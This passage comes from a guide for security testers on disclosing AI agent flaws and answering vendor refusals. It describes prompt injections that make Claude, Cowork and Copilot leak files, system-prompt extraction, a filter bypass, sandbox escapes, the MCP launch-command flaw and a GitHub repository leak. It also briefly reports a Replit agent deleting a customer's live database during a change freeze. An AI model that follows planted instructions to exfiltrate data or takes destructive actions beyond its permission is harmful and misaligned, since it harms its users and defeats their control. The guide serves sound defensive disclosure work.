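Rehberger summarized the distinction this way: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." That works well for his case, which had an obvious adversary, but less well when an agent deletes a user's files by accident, since the engineers who control the agent's permissions may still be the best people to fix the problem.

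Anthropic could have made a better argument by calling this a documented risk. Its documentation warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. But the documentation also described the default setting as access to "package managers only", which sounds safe, and Rehberger expected some users to assume it was. Even someone who had read the warning could reasonably have thought the default protected them.

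In January 2026, after the reversal, Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that planted text could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account in the same way. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's flaw but hadn't fixed it, and The Decoder reported this as an allegation. A tester who gets a refusal overturned should therefore ask straight away who will fix the problem and by when.

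Anthropic's current bounty rules don't mention prompt injection, but a tester whose finding involves stolen data can cite what the company told Rehberger as precedent.

### Four Copilot reports that Microsoft refused

In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, a security company that summarised the dispute, Microsoft argued that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or privileges. HackingPassion, a security blog, quotes Microsoft as telling Russell that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Microsoft's refusals look mostly right, but the reason differs in each case.

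**Direct prompt injection that exposed the system prompt.** A user got Copilot to reveal the instructions Microsoft had given it. Under Microsoft's published severity rules, extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, so Russell had little chance with this one. The rule is sensible. TecnetOne cites similar guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that exposure becomes a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or the product relies on it to enforce security. Russell would have needed to show something like a password in the prompt, and TecnetOne's account doesn't mention one or anything similar.

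**Indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt.** This case is less clear, because someone other than the user may have written the instructions, which weakens Microsoft's point about the user's own session. Still, the exposed text was Microsoft's own, and there is no sign that it reached anyone except the user. Microsoft was right about the harm Russell had shown, but under its rules it would rate the same kind of injection Critical or Important if planted text could make Copilot send the user's files to an attacker. A tester in this position should try that with invented data in their own accounts before disputing the refusal.

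Copilot rejects some types of file. Russell got around this by converting a rejected file to plain text and having Copilot rebuild it. Whether this matters depends on why the limit exists. If Copilot simply doesn't support those files, Russell found an awkward way to use one. If Microsoft blocks them to protect its systems, he bypassed a security control, and it then matters what a dangerous file could do once inside. Of the four refusals, this one most needed a better explanation. Russell could have asked Microsoft whether it enforces the limit for security reasons.

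**Running commands in Copilot's Linux environment.** Microsoft isolates this environment so that code can run there without reaching anything else, so running a command inside it is not enough to show a flaw. Russell's commands stayed inside the environment. To show a flaw, Russell would have had to reach another user's data or get out. A tester should also check that the commands really ran, because Microsoft's bounty excludes cases where the model only simulates running them. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs later used a Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

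Russell's main counterargument was that the problem could not be inherent in language models because Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. That is a fair answer to the claim that the behaviour is unavoidable. But Microsoft's stated reason was that no boundary had been crossed, and Claude's refusals don't show otherwise. They may show that Microsoft could make Copilot stricter, which would be a reasonable suggestion for the product team.

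Microsoft did patch a Copilot attack that January. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how Varonis researchers used a single link to take over a victim's Copilot session and extract private information. Reprompt also worked by feeding Copilot instructions, so the technique alone can't explain why Microsoft fixed it but refused Russell's reports. The more likely explanation is that Reprompt let an attacker take another person's data.

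### Whether these refusals are reasonable

Vendors have good reasons to refuse many AI reports. Their analysts have limited time, and machine-written submissions take up more and more of it. People outside the vendors can be wary too. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but it calls one report "sobering". In that report, the security company Zenity built a replica of a consulting firm's customer-service agent and showed that a single email could make it send customer data to an attacker. An analyst can quickly understand a demonstration like that.

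The second reason is that some of the risk comes with the useful feature. Microsoft (2025) accepts that indirect prompt injection is possible whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input. An assistant that reads incoming mail can't avoid such input. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, vendors would have a permanently open ticket for nearly every agent they sell, and those tickets wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix first.

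Third, there may be no complete fix. At a conference in June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A flaw from the same year let hidden instructions in a Word document make Microsoft 365 Copilot alter a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, so that they could spread to the next document. Microsoft released two fixes, but the attack still worked 144 days after disclosure (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*).

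But a vendor can often block the harm without solving prompt injection. For years, attackers could make chatbots leak private data by getting them to load an image from the attacker's site. Rehberger reported this to Microsoft in 2023, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Microsoft was the first vendor to address it, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT followed. Attackers could still mislead the models afterwards, but it was harder or impossible to get data out this way. "No discrete fix" is therefore a poor reason to refuse a report that identifies a specific way to leak data and suggests how to block it.

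Relying on warnings is also hard to defend when normal use of the product means ignoring them. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported PromptArmor's complaint that Anthropic told Cowork users to avoid giving it access to sensitive local files while encouraging them to use it for their everyday work. Neither company gave figures on how many users read such warnings, and even careful readers may not be able to act on them. Advice to stop Claude when it does something unexpected works only if the user is watching, and people use agents largely so that they don't have to watch.

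Anthropic reversed its decision only after Rehberger had published, which suggests that publication prompted the reversal, though the company might have caught its error anyway. If researchers come to believe that vendors will reconsider a closed report only after a blog post, more of them will publish early, while users are still exposed. Nobody knows how many similar reports vendors have wrongly closed that researchers never made public.

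Better evidence of harm can also persuade a vendor to act. It takes longer than publicity but doesn't put users at risk. When Rehberger reported another Copilot flaw in January 2024, Microsoft first rated it low severity. It reconsidered after he showed that the attack could steal login codes, and patched the flaw by July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*.

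On balance, asking whether a boundary was crossed is a good way to triage reports about agents. By that test, Microsoft's answers to Russell were mostly justified, and so was Anthropic's reversal. The mistake with Rehberger's report was classifying it by technique before anyone had checked who received the data.

### How to reply to a refusal

1. **Restate the harm without AI terms.** Words such as "prompt injection" and "model" encourage an analyst to file the report under model behaviour. Rehberger's finding could have opened with "A stranger can copy a user's files into their own account." This is also a check on the tester. Russell's first finding becomes "A user can read the product's instructions", which doesn't sound like much of a security problem.
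2. **Name the boundary.** Say who had no right to the data or action, what they obtained, and which control should have stopped them.
3. **Cite the vendor's own documentation.** Look for a promise about the feature, a description of the default settings or a rule that accepts this kind of harm. Save a dated copy, because the page may change.
4. **Ask which team owns the issue.** "Which team decides when the assistant may send mail?" is easier to answer than "Please reconsider." It may also get the report to someone who knows the code.
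5. **Escalate if the answer doesn't deal with the harm.** Start with the manager of the reporting programme, then try the company's general security contact, then a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. Send each of them the original report, the refusal and the reply to it.

Applied to the refused mail-assistant report, the first four steps could produce this message. The details are again invented.

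> Subject: Please reopen: a stranger can obtain documents from a user's mailbox
>
> Anyone who knows a user's email address can send one message and receive a private document from that user's mailbox, without the user opening the message or approving anything. The stranger has no permission to read the mailbox or send mail from it. With your default settings, a client's tax return went to the stranger in 24 of 40 runs. According to your help page (copy from 25 November attached), the assistant sends mail only when the user asks it to, but in these runs the user asked only for a summary. You described this as a known limitation of language models, but we aren't asking you to change the model. With your "Confirm new recipients" setting switched on, no document left the mailbox in 40 runs, but that setting is off by default. Which team decides when the assistant may send mail without asking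 the user? Please pass this report to that team and confirm that it has arrived. If your company has decided to accept the risk, please say so and tell us where customers can read about it.

The integrator might now answer that customers can turn the setting on. This "documented risk" argument depends on whether customers know the risk. If the settings page describes "Confirm new recipients" only as a way to avoid typing mistakes, the accounting firm had no reason to think that leaving it off would expose its clients. The tester can at least ask for a clear warning while continuing to argue for a safer default.

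If the integrator says the model provider has to fix the problem, the tester can point to the 40 runs with confirmation switched on, a setting the provider doesn't control. If the provider also rejects the report it received, the tester may need a coordinator.

The integrator might also confirm that it understands the harm and accepts the risk. The tester may think this is a bad decision, but it answers the report, and sending the same evidence again is unlikely to change it. New evidence might change it, such as a test showing that the attack also works on password-reset messages. Without new evidence, the remaining step is to make sure customers can find out about the risk.

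The tester should not threaten to publish in any of these messages. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action, for example, covers only disclosures that are unconditional and free of threats. The mail-assistant report gave a planned publication date from the start, and the tester can keep that date. Publishing earlier in response to a refusal would look like a threat and give the integrator less time to reconsider.

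## Failures that neither the vendor nor the integrator takes on

Sometimes everyone who receives a report turns it down for a fair reason. Suppose the mail assistant's model provider replies that any model will occasionally follow planted instructions, and that the integrator chose to let this one send mail. The integrator replies that its software only carried out the model's request, so the fault lies with the model. The volunteers who maintain the connector reply that it reads and sends mail as documented. All three replies are true, but a stranger can still get a tax return out of the accounting firm's mailbox.

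Findings get dropped this way because disclosure policies mostly cover defects in a single component, while the harm comes from several components working together. HashiCorp makes Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys, and its *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes concerns about the underlying AI model. That exclusion is reasonable, since a connector's maker can't retrain the model. But if a provider just as reasonably excludes whatever customers connect to its model, neither policy covers a failure that needs both the model and the connector.

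A finding can also stall when a shared component works as designed and the problem comes from how other people's products use it. OX Security, which sells software security tools, ran into this with MCP in 2026.

### The launch command in MCP

MCP lets an agent use tool servers on the internet or on the machine where the agent runs. To use a local server, the agent's software starts it as a program and exchanges text with it over standard input and output, a method called *stdio*. A configuration contains the command that starts the server, and the official MCP libraries, which developers use to add MCP to their products, run that command whatever it is. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that if the program isn't an MCP server, the user gets a connection error, but the program has already run.

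Whoever writes the configuration can run any program on the machine that uses it. This is fine when developers write it for their own laptops, but dangerous when a product lets strangers write it, because those programs then run on the product's server.

OX first saw the problem in GPT Researcher, an agent that let users add their own tool server. The researchers first suspected a library from LangChain, then traced the behaviour to the original MCP code underneath it, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

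OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to *Ox Security Report*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, whose author promotes his own security gateway for agents. Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of how these servers work, and added that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain said that application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input. The makers of FastMCP, another MCP library, said that the specification calls for starting a program. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio but did not change the code.

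ITPro quotes a different reply, in which Anthropic rejected the finding because the user has to approve a change to a file. That reason makes sense for a coding assistant such as Claude Code, which asks before it edits a configuration, but little sense for a software kit, which has no user to ask. Anthropic probably gave one answer as the maker of an agent and the other as the maintainer of a protocol, so a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge what the company refused.

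### Thirty reports instead of one

OX could not get the problem fixed at its source, so it reported the problem separately for each affected product. By the time it published its findings in April 2026, it had made more than 30 disclosures. The announcement, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, gives a total of ten CVEs, but its table lists only nine different ones because it repeats one. By August 2026, the *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* listed 12 CVEs from OX's own reports and five that other researchers had obtained for the same kind of mistake.

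OX's larger figures, from April, need more caution: over 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count doesn't measure exposed products, because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly and many products that use MCP never let a stranger choose the launch command. OX's most convincing evidence is that it ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

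Of the ten products in the April table, three had a patch and one had added a warning. OX marked the other six only as "reported". By August, OX had also named 13 projects and products whose maintainers had declined to treat the behaviour as a flaw, including some from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Some replied that their software was supposed to let users run code. Others said that they supplied only the transport layer, or that a sandbox contained the damage. OX conceded that a sandbox protects other users' data, but pointed out that an attacker could still use the computing power for free.

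LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM for building AI workflows, shows how a serious problem can go unresolved. OX found 915 copies that anyone on the internet could take over without logging in. Whoever put those copies on the public internet may be at fault if LangFlow was meant to run locally, but OX's August advisory still listed every version as affected. No CVE number had been assigned, so a security team that relies on CVE numbers to find its weak spots would not have learned about the problem.

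Reporting to each operator separately can work when everyone agrees on what the bug is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government body and an Indonesian city had fixed the same flaw in their own MCP servers. The flaw, found by researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact addresses on the attacker's behalf. Security teams have known about this type of bug for years, and fixing it didn't require anyone to take a position on MCP's design.

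### Who decides what MCP does

Most of OX's findings involved no AI misbehaviour. Someone supplied a command through a web page or over the network, and ordinary software ran it. The exception among OX's CVEs is Windsurf, a coding assistant, where planted text could lead the model to change the tool configuration without the user's approval. Even there, better model training would not change the launcher. The best-known company in the dispute trains models, but it was acting as a protocol maintainer, and a report to its model-safety address would have gone to people who couldn't change the relevant code.

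Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation a month before OX wrote to the company. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced on 9 December that the foundation's board would decide on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers would keep full control of its technical direction. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally". Anthropic promised to keep investing in the protocol and running its core infrastructure, so it presumably still has a lot of influence. But a tester who wants a change to MCP today needs to persuade the maintainers, because Anthropic can't formally settle the matter alone.

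The maintainers released a major revision of the specification on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the main changes as a design that no longer depends on sessions, new extensions, closer alignment with standard login systems and a policy for retiring old features. None of these changes limits which programs a local launch can start.

The Model Context Protocol security policy in place in July states that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. The policy counts injection bugs in the SDKs as vulnerabilities, and OX's finding at first looks like one, since text goes in and a command runs. Anthropic's answer is, in effect, that the text is supposed to be a command.

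Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* puts firmer duties on product builders. If a product offers one-click setup of a local server, it must show the user the full, exact command and get explicit approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox. The guide describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable".

In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues that the whole July revision shifts security work from the protocol to developers. One of his examples is the *state handle*, a piece of text that identifies something like a shopping cart between requests. Planted instructions could get an agent to reveal the handle, and if the server accepts the handle as proof of identity, a thief could use the cart. The official guidance is that servers should not accept it as proof, but each server's developer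 has to implement the check.

A tester who thinks the default is wrong can propose a different design to Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, which would be more useful than filing the same vulnerability report again. Besides routing reports, the group covers process isolation for stdio and how products can verify the programs they start.

### Would one change have protected everyone?

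OX's best argument is that so many developers made the same mistake. Other researchers had independently found it in five more products, which suggests that the kits make it easy to make without noticing. Careful developers made it too. Flowise, a tool for building agents, accepted only certain programs and stripped out special characters, which is roughly what Anthropic expects developers to do. OX got past the filter because some permitted programs could start other programs. It seems unreasonable to expect tens of thousands of developers, many with no security training, to do better on their own.

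OX suggested replacing free-form commands with a fixed list of approved servers, blocking high-risk programs, and requiring developers to opt in before a product could run arbitrary commands. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that the opt-in setting should make clear what it allows and warn developers not to expose it to user input. Developers would keep the feature, and auditors could search code for the setting. OX also wanted MCP server marketplaces to check what they publish. Nine of the 11 marketplaces it tested had accepted a harmless server imitating a malicious one. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all four ideas.

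Anthropic's position is stronger than "by design" makes it sound. A launcher has to launch programs, and the kit can't distinguish text written by the product's own developer from text sent by an anonymous visitor. Only the product has the information to do that. Every major programming language has a function for starting another program, and when a product passes a stranger's text to that function, the CVE is issued against the product rather than the language.

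The Flowise case shows that developers can't easily filter commands, but a filter inside the official kits could fail for the same reason. A fixed list of servers is a better idea, though it only helps if attackers can't edit the list, and the Windsurf attack worked by editing the configuration.

OX sorts its findings into four groups. Nobody has tested what an opt-in setting would have done in each, so the last column is an estimate based on how the attacks worked.

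| How the command got in | Example | Would an opt-in setting have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The product let users enter a launch command | GPT Researcher | Perhaps. Developers would see a warning, but would have to opt in to keep the feature |
| The product filtered commands, but the filter failed | Flowise | Probably not. The developers already knew about the risk |
| Planted text changed a coding assistant's configuration | Windsurf | Probably not. The assistant needs to start whatever servers its user chooses |
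| The product's web page offered only remote servers, but its software still accepted local ones | DocsGPT | Probably, unless the developers had opted in for another reason |

Eleven of the 17 products in OX's August advisory belong in the first row, so the value of the change depends mostly on how many of those developers would have taken the warning seriously. OX's claim that a root change would have "instantly" protected millions of users is too strong in any case, because every product would still have to adopt the new kit and release an update. Harmless products would need changes too, because the kit can't distinguish a fixed command from one that a user typed and would have to block both by default.

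The opt-in setting still looks worthwhile. It answers Anthropic's best objection because it doesn't require the kit to recognise untrusted input, and it would reach developers who never read the security policy. But Anthropic was right that products would have needed their own fixes either way, so OX's downstream reports were necessary.

### A private repository leaked through working parts

In the MCP launcher dispute, a tester could point to products that accepted commands from strangers, but it is hard to find any faulty code in a failure that the security company Invariant Labs described in May 2025. GitHub, the site where developers store and share code, offers an official MCP server that lets an agent work with a user's repositories. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with one public repository and several private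 ones, and connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus.

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one with planted instructions, then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one, where everybody could see it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

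GitHub's server worked as designed. It acts through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes, so it could reach the private repositories. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant assumed a user who had switched to "Always Allow". Invariant said many people do this, but gave no figures. The model followed instructions in text it should have ignored, as every model sometimes does. The three abilities behind the mail assistant's leak were all present here too, as Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out, and a single connector supplied them.

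Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve this through server changes alone, that better model training would not be enough, and that the fix had to come at the level of the whole agent. It suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the demonstration. The application that runs the agent is the natural place to enforce this rule because it has access to the whole task. A connector is less suited to enforcing it because MCP has had no protocol-level sessions since July 2026, so a server would have to keep its own record to link the reading of a private repository to a later public post.

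The analysis is good, but Invariant had a commercial interest and recommended two of its own products, one to enforce the rule and one to monitor connections. Near the top, the post also called the problem a "critical vulnerability" affecting GitHub's server, but it didn't explain until much further down that the server's code had no flaw. An analyst at GitHub who read only the opening would have looked for a bug that didn't exist.

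GitHub's response is hard to establish. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no CVE and no official reply. Someone else posted a reproduction to the server's public issue list in August 2025, and it went stale without an answer from GitHub. Arora also presents his own security tool in the post, but the missing reply still counts against GitHub. Invariant doesn't say in its post whether it contacted GitHub or Anthropic before publishing, so the problem may never have been properly reported, rather than reported and refused.

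That August, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access tokens and other secrets. It gave prompt injection as a reason and mentioned instructions planted in issues. The announcement may or may not have been a response to Invariant. The check covers the most damaging kind of leak, since a stolen token can give access to many other systems, but it wouldn't recognise a salary or a plan to move abroad, so most of what Invariant leaked would still have gone through.

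So GitHub did fix part of the problem, which is consistent with the claim that "GitHub alone cannot fix it." Testers should be somewhat suspicious of such statements, including their own. If they tell a company that a problem is architectural and beyond its control, the company has little reason to keep reading their report.

### When the user said "always allow"

In both cases, part of the responsibility fell to a user who clicked a button. In September, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a later test of this by OX. A malicious MCP server asked Claude Code, running the older Haiku 3.5 model, for a harmless file, and the user approved with "always allow". The server then asked for a type of file that often contains passwords and got it without another approval prompt.

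According to OX's summary, Anthropic responded that this is the documented behaviour once a user grants the permission, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary". It is good for a model provider to admit the second point, which means that nobody should count on Claude to notice a trick and that protection has to come from the permission system.

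But Anthropic also makes the permission system. If the approval is the boundary, deciding what it covers is a security decision, and a user who allowed one harmless file may not have meant to allow access to every file the tool can open. A tester could leave the model out of the report and ask for approvals that apply to one file or folder. That request is narrower than "stop Claude being fooled" and much harder to pass on to someone else.

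The other coding assistants examined in OX's advisory required at least one click before a configuration changed, and their makers decided that the click ruled out a vulnerability. OX objected that the user might not know what the change did. A reasonable test, from MCP's own guidance for one-click setup, is whether the person saw the full command before approving it.

### Proposals to share responsibility

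Some security companies want to settle these arguments in advance, as the cloud industry did. When businesses began moving their systems to rented computers, they weren't sure who should answer for a breach, so the industry adopted a *shared responsibility model*. The cloud provider secures the buildings, hardware and basic software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts, settings and applications. The exact division depends on how much of the system the provider runs.

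Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* divides responsibility for AI across three layers. For a standalone assistant, the vendor secures the platform and its interface, and customers control what data they put in and who has access. For browsers, copilots and products with plugins, the vendor must provide sandboxing, permissions and safe interfaces, while customers vet the extensions they install. For agents that organisations build on a model, the organisation is responsible for design and data flows, and the provider is responsible for the model and its infrastructure.

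The author's company looks for flaws in AI products, and says that vendors almost universally answered its reports with "It's not our problem". The company would benefit from a reporting model that obliged vendors to accept more reports. Its complaint is still believable because many policies exclude AI failures, but the article gives no count of reports or list of vendors.

Applying the proposal to the cases above doesn't settle much. In the launcher dispute, OX could cite the proposal's duty to provide safe interfaces and conclude that MCP's maintainers should change the kits. Anthropic could cite the proposal's requirement that organisations that build agents answer for their own design. MCP is also free software with an open group of maintainers, not a service that a vendor rents to customers, so it isn't clear that any of the proposal's layers fits.

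For the GitHub failure, the shared-responsibility model would require Anthropic, as the maker of Claude Desktop, to provide good permission controls, and the user to choose and manage the connection to GitHub. That is a fair start, but a scheme with only vendors and customers has no obvious place for GitHub, which neither made the assistant nor decided to install the connector. The cloud version worked partly because it divided things that physically belonged to one side or the other, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on the AI model, the permissions and the incoming text all at once.

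In a newsletter recommending security controls for agents, Secure Agentics argues that contracts already settle who is responsible. Under model providers' terms, customers must judge the outputs for themselves, and UK data protection law will usually treat the organisation that deploys an agent as responsible for the personal data it handles. Readers who accept this argument have a reason to buy such controls, but the basic warning is sound. An accounting firm that expects its AI supplier to cover the cost of a leak should check the contract.

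The party that pays for a failure may not be able to fix it. In the newsletter's example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, during a period when it was supposed to change nothing. The newsletter argues that a British financial firm in the customer's place would have had to answer to the regulator. But only Replit could change its product, and it then separated test systems from live ones more strictly and added a mode in which the agent only plans.

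For reporting, it is more useful to divide the work by what each party controls than by layer. Each row below names something the relevant party could change.

| Party | MCP launch command | Leak through GitHub's server |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and kit maintainers | Require developers to opt in to arbitrary commands | No specific change |
| Connector maker | No specific change | Check outgoing text for secrets; offer a mode limited to one repository |
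| Integrator | Never let a stranger choose the command | Ask again before private data goes anywhere public |
| Model provider | No change, except for attacks that start with planted text | Train the model to resist planted instructions |
| Deploying customer | Keep the product off the public internet and isolate it | Give the agent only the repositories it needs |

The table helps a tester check a claim that a failure is "not our problem," though it can't make anyone accept the report. If the mail assistant's integrator says the provider should fix the failure, the tester can ask which change it expects and whether the provider has agreed to make it. If a kit's maintainers say that developers must filter their input, the tester can ask for an example of a filter that works, and OX's result with Flowise would have been a very good reason to ask.

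The mail assistant's tester now has three refusals, and could send the integrator a reply like this one. The details are invented.

> You told us the model provider should fix this. The provider says it will keep training the model but cannot promise that the model will ignore every planted instruction. It also says products should limit what the model can send. The connector's maintainers say they leave confirmation to the product. In our tests, your "Confirm new recipients" setting stopped the loss in all 40 runs. Only your company can switch it on by default. If you expect another party to stop this, please tell us which party, what it should change, and whether it has agreed.

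The tester should get permission before passing on what one company wrote in confidence. With all the replies in one place, the integrator can no longer assume that someone else is dealing with the failure.

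## Coordinating fixes on both sides

Suppose the reply persuades the mail assistant's integrator to change its default and the model provider to train against the hidden text. The two companies are now fixing the same problem at different speeds. If the integrator finishes within a week and announces exactly what it fixed, attackers learn what to try on every other product that uses the same model. If everyone stays silent until the provider has finished, customers of those products spend weeks exposed to a risk they could reduce by changing a setting.

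The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) publishes detailed guidance on cases like this. Its *CVD in a Nutshell* reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to two questions that each participant keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when participants have nothing left to do and nobody left to inform.

### Who hears first

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes vertical from horizontal supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products share one faulty component. When a tester reports a flaw in a product and the product's vendor traces it to a library, the library's maker writes a fix, which every vendor using the library then has to build in. On Android phones, a library fix might have to pass through Google, the phone's manufacturer and the network carrier, and each step makes it less likely to arrive on time. In a horizontal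 chain, several vendors have each built the same flaw into their products, perhaps because a protocol was vague or they copied the same bad example, so each has to write its own fix.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is horizontal, so each of those companies needs a report. The mail assistant's problem looks vertical, since its model is a shared component, but the integrator doesn't have to wait for the model provider's fix. The tester has already tested both layers, so they can report to the integrator and then the provider on the same day.

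### Who may tell whom, and until when

Under CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, an embargo must end at a fixed date and time and should last from a few days to a few months. Unlike a non-disclosure agreement, it has no legal force. Anyone may refuse it or leave early, but they should tell the others whether they will stay silent. The others may leave them out of future cases.

Participants can bring in new people without breaking the embargo. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends including every known vendor of affected software, plus customers, outside experts or regulators where necessary. Newcomers should accept the embargo before they see the report. The mail assistant's tester can add this line to both reports: "You may share this with other affected companies if they first agree not to publish before 25 February." Otherwise, a cautious integrator may assume it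 can't forward the report.

When parties propose different embargo lengths, CERT/CC's rule is to start with the shortest. If the integrator wants 14 days, the tester 90 and the provider 180, they start with 14 and immediately discuss an extension. Everyone is then covered by some agreement from the start, and whoever wants more time has to explain why, though this seems harsh on the provider. If they can't agree, they can appoint a case lead or ask a coordinator to act as one.

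A company can't get extra time by ignoring the proposal. Under CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes*, a reporter may treat silence as a refusal and publish, though CERT/CC encourages another attempt first. Reporters may also withhold the details until the recipient accepts an embargo. The mail assistant's tester gave up that leverage by sending the details with the proposed date. This was probably right, because people were already using the product and a week of negotiation would have delayed the fix.

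Some vendors have a policy of publishing quickly. In CERT/CC's example, a vendor that publishes within seven days of being told about a vulnerability is to be added to a case with three weeks left in the embargo. The others can wait two weeks before telling that vendor, so that its deadline matches theirs. They could also shorten the embargo or leave the vendor out until publication, but CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes leaving it out as nearly always the worst choice. If the fast vendor is an agent's integrator, the two-week delay could harm its customers, who would go without the confirmation step in the meantime.

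### How the Vultron protocol tracks a case

CERT/CC's embargo rules are part of Vultron, a protocol meant to let organisations share the status of a case even if they use different tracking systems. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) builds the protocol from three state machines, each with a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. For every participant, one machine tracks the handling of the report, another the embargo, and the third the state of the case.

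The case state consists of six yes-or-no facts, each with its own letter: whether the vendor knows about the flaw (V), a fix is ready (F), the fix is deployed (D), the public knows about the flaw (P), a working attack is public (X), and anyone has seen real attacks (A). A capital letter means yes and a lowercase letter means not yet. These facts determine whether participants can start an embargo.

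| Case state | What it means | Can participants start an embargo? |
|---|---|---|
| P, X or A | The flaw or an attack is public, or real attacks have begun | No |
| VFDpxa | The fix is deployed and nothing is public | Normally no, but they may need one while downstream vendors catch up |
| VFdpxa | The fix is ready but not deployed | Yes, briefly |
| Other states with p, x and a | Nobody has a finished fix, and nothing is public | Yes |

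Once the mail assistant's integrator has deployed the confirmation step, its state is VFDpxa, while the provider, which has no fix ready, is still at Vfdpxa. The integrator no longer needs secrecy for its own product, but other products may still need the provider's improvement, which is a reason to continue the embargo.

The letter F doesn't suit models very well, because Vultron has no state for a failure that still happens but less often. If a new version cut Model A's harmful attempts from 22 to four in 40 runs, the provider might call that a fix, but the tester might disagree. They can avoid an argument by agreeing on a target at the start, such as no more than five harmful attempts in 100 runs of the tester's script.

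CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* describes Vultron as a research project, so a tester shouldn't expect a vendor's reporting system to support it. The six facts still make a useful checklist for emails between the parties.

### What a coordinator adds

A group of *N* participants contains (*N*² − *N*)/2 pairs. The tester, the integrator and the provider form only three pairs and can coordinate by email. Nine more integrators would bring the group to 12 participants and 66 pairs, and somebody would almost certainly miss a change of date.

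CERT/CC used to handle such cases by talking to each party separately, which kept information contained but made CERT/CC a bottleneck. It now usually opens a private discussion on its VINCE platform, where reporters and vendors can talk directly. Not everyone agrees to join, and if VINCE goes down, CERT/CC can't coordinate effectively.

A coordinator can also look for a security contact, pass on a report without revealing who wrote it, and help settle disputes over timing. CERT/CC's *General Tips* lists several coordinators, including CERT/CC itself, national bodies in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and some large vendors and bounty operators.

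The mail assistant's tester doesn't need a coordinator while both companies are responding. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive after at least two weeks of failed contact if the agreed date has also passed. If there was no agreed date, the vendor's last reply must be at least six weeks old. The reporter may then publish, but should send the vendor a copy a few days before publishing.

If the two companies disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw, a coordinator can host the discussion but can't make either company fix anything. Cattell and colleagues proposed an independent panel to decide such disputes, using the developer's published description of what the model is and isn't meant to do. For agents, the panel would need a similar description of the whole product, because the mail assistant may fail to do what it is meant to do even when the model behaves as its developer intended.

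### Reports that went to many AI companies

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' services. One affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the other affected all of these except Meta AI.

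| Company | CERT/CC notified it | Notice before publication | Response shown in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
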